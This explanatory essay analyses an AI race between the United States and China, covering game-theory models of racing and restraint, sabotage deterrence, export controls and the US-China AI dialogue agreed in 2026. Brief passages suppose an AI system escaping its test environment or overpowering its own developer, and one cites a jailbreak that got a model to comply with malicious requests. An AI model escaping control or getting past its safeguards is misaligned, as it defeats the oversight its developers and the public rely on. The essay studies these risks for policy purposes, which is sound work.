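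Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of the true numbers would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, publicly showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they sped up their own satellite programme. These cases fit the theory, but they are few and were chosen to illustrate it. The missile race was also mainly about how many weapons to build, while the model is about how safely to develop a new one.

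For AI, the practical difficulty is that nobody knows how decisive a lead would be. If a lead of a few months usually disappears through luck or copying, telling a rival about one's capabilities will probably reduce the danger. But if AI systems improve themselves so fast that a small lead decides the race, disclosure could make both sides more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that safety falls when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then relies partly on the other's caution.

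### Is the race a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for racing by accepting its premises. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race would be disastrous for three reasons:

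1. **War.** A technology that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's survival, so the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Strict secrecy would make this worse, while weak secrecy would let the rival steal the technology and keep up.
2. **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would be able to defeat its own developer's as well. It could also gain such an advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it.
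3. **Concentrated power.** As Forethought warned of a merged Western project, the few people in charge could seize power at home, ending the democracy that an American victory was supposed to protect.

On this view, even a country that won the race could expect to regret it. Racing alone is therefore worse than restraining together, which makes the situation a stag hunt, or what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a country that restrains alone gets 0. Restraint then has the higher expected value whenever the other side is more than 1/9 likely to restrain. They conclude that an agreement could work with quite imperfect inspections.

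The argument's structure is more convincing than its numbers, which are only illustrative. With the payoffs in the earlier stag hunt, a government needed to be 67 percent sure that its rival would cooperate, not 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing would be rational. If American officials saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if they held back, they would go ahead. To change their minds, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

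The main formal objection is Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considers two countries that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. A disaster would hurt both of them, whoever caused it. Each country faces that danger whether it deploys first or waits for its rival to do so, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which both countries rationally deploy even though they expect to be worse off as a result. This region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

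The original table shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose any race carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs both countries 10, so that everyone loses 2 unless both restrain. If China is certain to race, the United States gets −2 by restraining and 0 by racing. Racing is still better by 2, exactly as before the disaster was added, which is Tan's point. But if China might restrain, a worse disaster makes restraint more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman argue. The result changes again if a second racer adds its own separate 20 percent chance of disaster, for a total of 36 percent:

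| Cost of disaster to each country | Does a second racer add danger? | Best choice if China races | Restraint pays if China's chance of restraining is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | Race | 67% |
| 100 | No | Race | 10% |
| 10 | Yes | Race | 29% |
| 20 | Yes | Restrain | Always pays |

Much therefore depends on whether one country's caution makes the world safer while its rival is racing. Tan assumes it does not. This seems right if the rival is about to deploy an uncontrollable system, but wrong if each project is a separate source of accidents. Tan also assumes the winner takes nearly everything. Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that finishing second is less terrible, and making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. A government could impose liability on companies, but it is hard to see who would collect damages from a great power.

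Roussel and colleagues let caution matter more. In their model a careful country can still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. A country that races has a 15 percent chance of causing one if it wins. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. Their equations give these thresholds for two countries that are exactly level:

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both restrain if C is above |
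|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and small leads count for a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, and small leads count for a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the countries are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. However, "pausing" in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban, because when both countries pause, one of them still wins the race safely. A real ban would give neither country the prize, so it might be harder to accept.

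A country that is behind may also be harder to persuade than the leader. If small leads count for a lot and the leader would win 88 percent of races run at the same speed, then in the model the leader pauses and the follower races whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader can probably win without taking risks, while the follower cannot. Other work partly supports this. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the two sides are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding. In its game, an unsafe move always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but each player's risk of losing everything builds up. Once that risk can exceed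 about 13 percent, two players who always choose the safe move do better overall than two who never do. Behaviour in an experimental game is a poor guide to how a government would decide about national survival, but the finding suggests that American restraint alone might not reassure China enough to make it slow down.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of sabotage could discourage racing even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if it could produce a superintelligence capable of dominating them. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. They expect this threat to deter each country from an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after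 mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

The original prisoner's dilemma shows how the threat of sabotage could deter racing. Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back, while a side that races alone gets 5 if its project succeeds but only 1 if its rival sabotages it. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, racing alone is worth 5 − 4q on average. That is less than 4 if q is above 25 percent, so sabotage doesn't have to be reliable to deter. But the rival has to notice the project first. If it would notice only half the time, and could then stop the project only 40 percent of the time, q would be 20 percent and the deterrent would fail.

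Critics have focused on these practical conditions. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), identifies as a key assumption that there is some level of AI progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they might not be able to observe enough, because a laboratory's discovery of a better training method may not be obvious in the way a missile launch is. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Another difference is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it would have to sabotage a superintelligence project before the system was ready, and so risk war on the basis of a forecast.

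Some critics also doubt that governments have the foresight to act against a rival's project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja say they expect national security officials to understand the stakes. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one recommended it, and that the right measures could make this impulse more stable. They add that if a country let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have reason to worry, because they too could suffer if it lost control of those systems.

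Threats of sabotage could plausibly restrain both countries, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) predicts, but they are still risky. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call deterrence promising and prefer it to a race, though they expect it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. They also warn of military escalation, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. *The Manhattan Trap* lists fear of a rival's project, which is supposed to restrain both countries under MAIM, as the first of its three dangers.

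A leading country might try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which the weaker country first decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive advantage and then chooses whether to exploit it. A leader that plans to exploit its advantage also has reason to promise that it won't, so a promise alone does little to reassure the rival. A more convincing signal would make exploitation less rewarding, for example by giving outsiders some control over the AI system, but this requires the leader to give up part of what it was racing for.

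### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models treat a country as one player, but companies build most frontier AI systems, and a company bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose racing alone has the same 20 percent chance of a disaster in which the country loses 10, but the company responsible can lose only 1. The company's payoff from racing alone is 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, which is still more than the 4 it would get if both sides held back. Companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a stag hunt. A government can correct this with fines or licensing at home, but until it does, its own promise to hold back gives rivals little assurance. Roussel and colleagues mention elections as another complication, since a party that wants to stay in office may prefer quick results to its country's long-term interest.

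Holding back requires more trust in each rival when there are more of them. In the stag hunt above, a country had to be at least 67 percent sure that its single rival would hold back. If it faced five rivals who decided independently, and any one of them could spoil the benefits of restraint by racing, it would have to be about 92 percent sure of each. This will matter more if other countries catch up.

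The models also usually assume that everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose American officials put the chance of disaster at 20 percent and Chinese officials put it at 5 percent. China's payoff from racing alone is then 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so China races whatever the United States does. The Americans, who would have preferred mutual restraint, expect this and race too. One doubtful government is enough to produce this result, and it could easily be the American one, since President Trump has compared warnings about AI to hoaxes. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may therefore be as useful as promising restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation, but governments will act on those risks only if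 they believe in them.

The belief that a winner could dominate permanently is probably the hardest to deal with, because it removes the punishment that repeated cooperation depends on. Suppose a cheater has a probability w of gaining a permanent lead before its rival can respond, after which it gets 5 in every period. With detection after one period, restraint requires δ to be at least 1/(3(1 − w)). This is the original 1/3 if w is 0. If w is one half, it rises to 2/3, or to about 0.90 when detection takes four periods. If w is above 2/3, no amount of patience is enough. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that winning would bring such a decisive advantage. But a government that wrongly believes it would could still start racing, and its rival may then decide that it has to race too.

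## Why do some oppose cooperation or want it kept narrow?

People who expect a lead in AI to be very valuable often conclude that the United States should secure that lead before negotiating with China. Other critics fear that talks would weaken American export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and other technology abroad) or grow into global control of AI. Some think the dangers are too small to need a treaty. In China, some suspect that Americans talk about safety to hold China back.

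Some of these objections apply to any contact between the two governments, and others only to binding limits on what companies may build or release. Anthropic, the White House and the Chinese government all say they want talks of some kind, so most of the dispute is about limits and what each side should have to give up first.

### Securing a lead first

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made the fullest version of this case in *2028* (May 2026). The paper argues that the United States could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. When rivals are nearly level, companies hurry to release models and governments hesitate to regulate them, so a comfortable lead would leave more room for caution. A lead would also give Washington more influence over what Beijing agrees to.

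Suppose an American company wants to spend six months testing a dangerous new model. With an 18-month lead, it could do so and still release the model a year before a Chinese equivalent appeared. With the eight-month lead that US government testers estimated in April, it would be two months ahead. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team likewise takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

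Anthropic's evidence is mostly about computing power. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total processing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and 2 percent as much in 2027. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The company also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

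The evidence that chips matter is strong, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would slow, and part of its paper is out of date. Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private, but two months later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, its largest model.

Using a lead for caution also leaves less of it for influence. If the United States is 18 months ahead and spends 12 of them on precautions while China continues, it has a six-month lead left to bargain with. If China also slowed down by 12 months, the United States would keep its whole lead. Someone who wants to use a lead for safety therefore has a reason to want Chinese restraint as well.

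Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved some way towards using the lead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. One reply was Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). President Trump takes a similar view and has argued for unfettered development to keep the American lead, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

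Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be and how long it must last. A slightly better model does not obviously give the United States military dominance over a country with strong manufacturing, energy and engineering. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one. Advocates of a lead can partly answer the point about dominance, because a model that finds software flaws can give its owner a large advantage in espionage within weeks. They have a weaker answer to the question about control, because a larger lead does not by itself make a system controllable.

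Few people who want a lead in AI reject cooperation altogether. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join later if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. Anthropic also supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, but expects it to work best when the American lead is large. That may be true of an agreement that requires China to give something up, but it is less convincing for simple warnings about accidents. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings in September 2026, when most estimates put the American lead at under a year.

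### Export controls as the price of talks

Some supporters of export controls worry that China will demand weaker ones in return for talking about safety, and that American officials who want a successful summit will agree. They can point to a recent trade involving the Affiliates Rule, which the US Commerce Department adopted in September 2025 to extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms those companies owned. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan that autumn, the US suspended the rule for a year and China suspended new controls of its own on rare earths, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes.

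Washington then relaxed its chip controls too. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chips to approved customers in China, and since January 15, 2026 officials have reviewed licence applications for such chips case by case. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips would presumably first enter the United States for laboratory testing and incur a 25 percent tariff. In both cases Washington made concessions in trade dealings, and neither source mentions a Chinese promise on AI safety in return. The precedents show that an administration will bargain with controls, but they don't show that safety talks lead it to do so.

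The newest control covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. Older rules restricted chip sales, so a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia processors could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model over the internet. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said that existing licence requirements also covered sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Quartz (2026), but Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

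Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the rule could delay it into 2027. Better American defences against distillation had already delayed the model.

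If Chinese developers released new models half as often, their lag behind the frontier would grow, but it would not double. Suppose each new Moonshot model is eight months behind the frontier when it comes out and the frontier moves steadily. With releases every six months, Moonshot's best model would be 8 to 14 months behind, or 11 on average. With releases every 12 months, it would be 8 to 20 months behind, or 14 on average. China's lag could be shorter if other Chinese developers release something better in between, or longer if less computing power makes each new model worse. Companies can also adapt. Zhipu responded to its delay by releasing a smaller model, which it says matches the performance of models three or four times its size. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly to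 run models but also to train them. The rule will probably slow Chinese developers down, but it is too new to know by how much.

Controls and talks have so far continued side by side:

| Date | American controls | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | China suspends new rare-earth controls |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 chips | Trade truce continues |
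| July 2026 | Officials accuse Moonshot of copying an American model and threaten sanctions | Two months after the presidents met in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Main chip controls remain, and China complains about them | Governments agree on an AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 19, 2026 | Rule on rented computing takes effect | Presidents meet in Shenzhen |

The same official was sometimes involved in both. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to blacklist Moonshot. Moonshot denied that its model's performance came from distillation. In September Bessent pressed Chinese officials to set up the incident channel.

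This record counts against the claim that the United States must choose between controls and talks, at least when the talks are modest. But China might have offered more without the controls, and Washington might have imposed stricter ones without the talks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test relations further. Beijing would have to concede much more in an agreement that required inspections or real restraint than it does for a telephone line, and it might make relief from the controls a condition.

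Some opponents also fear that Chinese experts would learn technical secrets from the talks. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up through talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation, and does not mention safety meetings. Governments have held few such meetings, so the absence of known leaks proves little. The risk depends on the subject, because a warning that a system has escaped its test environment reveals much less than a method for training models to plan. Sceptics add that the Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty on biological weapons. This is a reason to doubt unverified promises of restraint, but not to refuse a warning.

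### Fear of global control

The White House accepts dialogue with China but wants to limit what it can become. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He said the United States was committed to diplomacy on the subject but rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

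Some opponents worry that cooperation would expand in small steps. Two governments might agree on what counts as an AI incident, which would lead them to agree on common tests. They would create a body to run the tests, other countries would join, and the body would begin to decide which models may go on sale. Each step would look reasonable, but Americans would end up living under rules made by officials they cannot vote out. People who fear concentrated power would also object to giving one body so much authority.

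*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington asked members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new institutions for governing AI, while Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The group's technology and commerce officials met in North Carolina on September 1. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said its harmful elements needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

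The fear of drift has some basis. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan notes that national governments cite its language when they act at home. A channel for warning another government about an accident would have far less power than a world regulator, because it gives no one authority over a company and either country can stop using it. Under the US Constitution, a formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. International bodies can be useful without power over their members. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, the head of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

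American officials at the G20 opposed more than a world regulator. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) reports that they also warned other countries against an "FDA for AI", in which regulators would approve models before release as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Kratsios promoted "Carolina Principles" for other countries to adopt. TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範* ("US urges countries to interfere less in AI rules at G20 technology meeting") cites a Reuters report that these aims broadly match those of the largest AI companies, nearly all of them American.

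Fear of foreign control is a reason to oppose global regulation, but not to oppose Brazil, for example, deciding which models can be used in Brazil. Opposing that requires a separate argument against strict regulation of any kind. People who object only to global control could still accept matching American and Chinese laws against publishing the weights of very dangerous models, while those who also object to strict rules at home could accept little beyond warnings and shared research.

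### Is the danger overstated?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI needs no extraordinary measures. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products well. The last two stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, which would give regulators time to respond.

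Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by controlling the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters and secure browsers are better places to stop the fraud. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers would require unprecedented international coordination and would become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. It would also make everyone depend on those developers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing many institutions to withstand and repair harm. Resilience suits decentralised governance because thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies can each strengthen their own defences without a treaty.

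They clarified the limits of the argument in *Common Ground Between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025 and written with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, but that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon. They also supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

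Events in 2026 support parts of each view. British officials found that the autumn's AI-assisted attackers were exploiting old, known weaknesses, which ordinary security work can fix. After the makers of the Firefox browser got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so defenders can benefit quickly from the same abilities that help attackers. But Amodei writes that models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Adoption can evidently be fast in the one industry where it would speed up AI development. The attack on Hugging Face also did serious harm, and that harm didn't depend on slow-moving institutions adopting AI.

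Resilience is weakest against harms that spread before anyone can repair them, such as an engineered disease. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not cover a nuclear-armed government that mistakes a rival's malfunctioning system for an attack. Their argument is therefore a good one against treaties that try to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, but it gives no reason to refuse technical talks. It gives some reason to welcome such talks, since Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect better evidence about AI failures.

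### Chinese suspicion of containment

Chinese critics can cite American safety advocates to support their suspicions. In his September essay calling for slower progress, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to restrict China's use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, describes the hostile response from China's commerce ministry. From Beijing's perspective, American companies would slow down voluntarily while Chinese companies were forced to, and the United States would stay ahead. Two months later, the American government restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

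The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that in 2021 and 2022 American concern shifted from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular, which led to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. Anthropic says openly in its May paper that a large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition as well as AI governance. A Chinese official who reads the paper could reasonably ask whether the safety talks it supports are meant to reduce a common danger or to manage a weaker rival.

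Limits on open-weight models raise the same suspicion. Open weights and low prices help Chinese developers compete with American companies that have more chips, so a ban on publishing dangerous weights would formally apply to everyone but hurt Chinese companies more. When Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions four days after the release of Kimi K3, he complained about intellectual property theft rather than any danger from the model, and he said that the United States supported open-source AI. Chinese companies may still conclude that Washington objects to openness mainly when it helps China.

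Warnings about the danger may be correct even if the motives behind them are suspect. An American company may want to weaken a competitor and still be right that criminals could use a published model to make a weapon, and some of the victims could be Chinese. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has warned that AI could threaten human survival. A stronger objection is that a rule could burden China much more than the United States. China could reject such a rule even if it accepted that the danger was real.

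Beijing objects mostly to the terms of cooperation. In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, which is more than Washington will accept, and Chinese officials have kept talking despite the chip controls. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline. China would find a limit on open weights easier to accept if the limit depended on a test of what a model can do, Chinese experts helped design the test, and American companies such as Meta were also barred from publishing models that failed. The United States could make the offer more believable by applying the rule to its own companies first, but people who want to secure a lead would probably object to that too.

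## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold government talks about AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI events. Their leaders had also said that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons and, according to the American side, over major military action. These are political promises that no court can enforce. The two countries have not agreed to restrict open weights or to set any other limit on what companies may build or release.

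### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on frontier AI that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. They resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and meet again. The declaration set no deadlines and left each country free to choose its own policies.

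The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park started a series of AI summits and led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The United States and China both signed its declaration, but they soon stopped signing the same summit texts. China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. At the UN, however, each country backed the other's AI resolution in 2024.

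Separately from the Bletchley summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to direct talks on AI when they met in California two weeks later, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later joined Anthropic, led the American delegation. According to Brookings, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted from military AI into politics and trade.

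Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part in a supporting role, so the Chinese side had some expertise. The two sides may have differed more in purpose than in expertise. China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used their climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risks. If so, sending more Chinese engineers would not have solved the problem, because officials whose job is to repair the relationship will naturally bring up export controls, which are a large part of what is damaging it.

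The two sides issued no joint statement in Geneva and did not meet again. In September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement in the meantime. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement is much clearer than the Bletchley text because it concerns a single decision that very few people can make, but it doesn't specify what control requires. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and a president had six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but using information that nobody had time to check.

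Brookings points out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought it sensible to keep people in charge, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. This makes the promise fairly robust, because neither country has much reason to break it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that talks can change what either government does.

### Two national plans in 2025

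The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025, but each published an AI plan that July. The White House released America's AI Action Plan, which gave recommendations to federal agencies, on July 23. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which made proposals to other countries, at a conference in Shanghai on July 26. Neither plan contained a promise to the other government.

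The American plan described AI as a race to win. It called for exporting American AI to allies, closing gaps in chip controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese plan called for cooperation through the UN and more help for developing countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI. Despite these differences, the two countries reached an agreement within 14 months.

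The plans did overlap in calling for better testing of AI systems and better preparation for AI incidents, which are close to the topics the two governments later agreed to discuss. Both also promoted open models, which the American plan credited with "geostrategic value", as Brookings notes. Neither government was therefore inclined to restrict the publication of model weights, even though a common minimum rule would be most useful there.

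### Claude Mythos and the June export order

Brookings identifies an announcement by Anthropic on April 7, 2026 as the turning point for official talks. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead it set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems against the attacks that Mythos had made possible. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

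The announcement gave each government a reason to talk. Chinese officials knew that an American company had a tool for finding flaws in software, possibly including software used by Chinese banks and ministries, and that Chinese defenders had no access to the tool. American officials could expect a Chinese developer to build something similar within a year and perhaps publish the weights. Presidents Trump and Xi would have met in May anyway, but the announcement helps explain why AI became a more important subject.

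On June 9, after that meeting, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it was still limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

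The order matters for cooperation because any agreement with China would require the American government to make its own companies comply. Here the government got a leading model off the market within three days of release, without a new law. But an export order controls what foreigners can use, and would not obviously stop a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or selling it to Americans. Brookings considers the episode a setback for stable AI governance in the United States, and a Chinese negotiator might also wonder how long an American promise would last if the rules could change this quickly.

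### Beijing, May 2026

According to an article from Fudan University, the Wall Street Journal reported a week before Trump's visit to Beijing that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Wire China reports that American media expected the presidents to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed these subjects.

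The two governments described the result differently. Bessent spoke of a protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On May 19 the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed on talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of promoting AI's development and then of improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors or give a date.

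American experts also disagreed about what the talks should produce, and a Brookings analysis sets out the main positions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would probably restrict China's AI development, along with modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expected less and suggested a crisis-management mechanism in which the governments would define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. The Brookings analysis argues that even this is too ambitious. It recommends regular exchanges between technical experts about testing and safeguards, with neither side making concessions in return for action by the other.

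In September, the two governments announced measures that combine parts of the last two proposals. The measures include a crisis channel of the kind Triolo had in mind, but no published red lines. They also include talks of the kind Brookings recommended, though trade officials led the first round.

### Washington, September 2026

On September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls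 on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Chinese officials said much less about the talks. Li called them "not bad". The official account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had only one sentence on AI, at the end, and did not mention the American proposal. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting four days later as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.

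Xi's state visit ended on September 25, and each government then announced the same two commitments in its own words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
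| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both sides "agreed to establish" it | The same |

The different names are a small reason to be cautious about trusting one side's account. Stan reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement used "AI" throughout, so even if Xi did agree to the new term, Chinese officials were not using it a day later.

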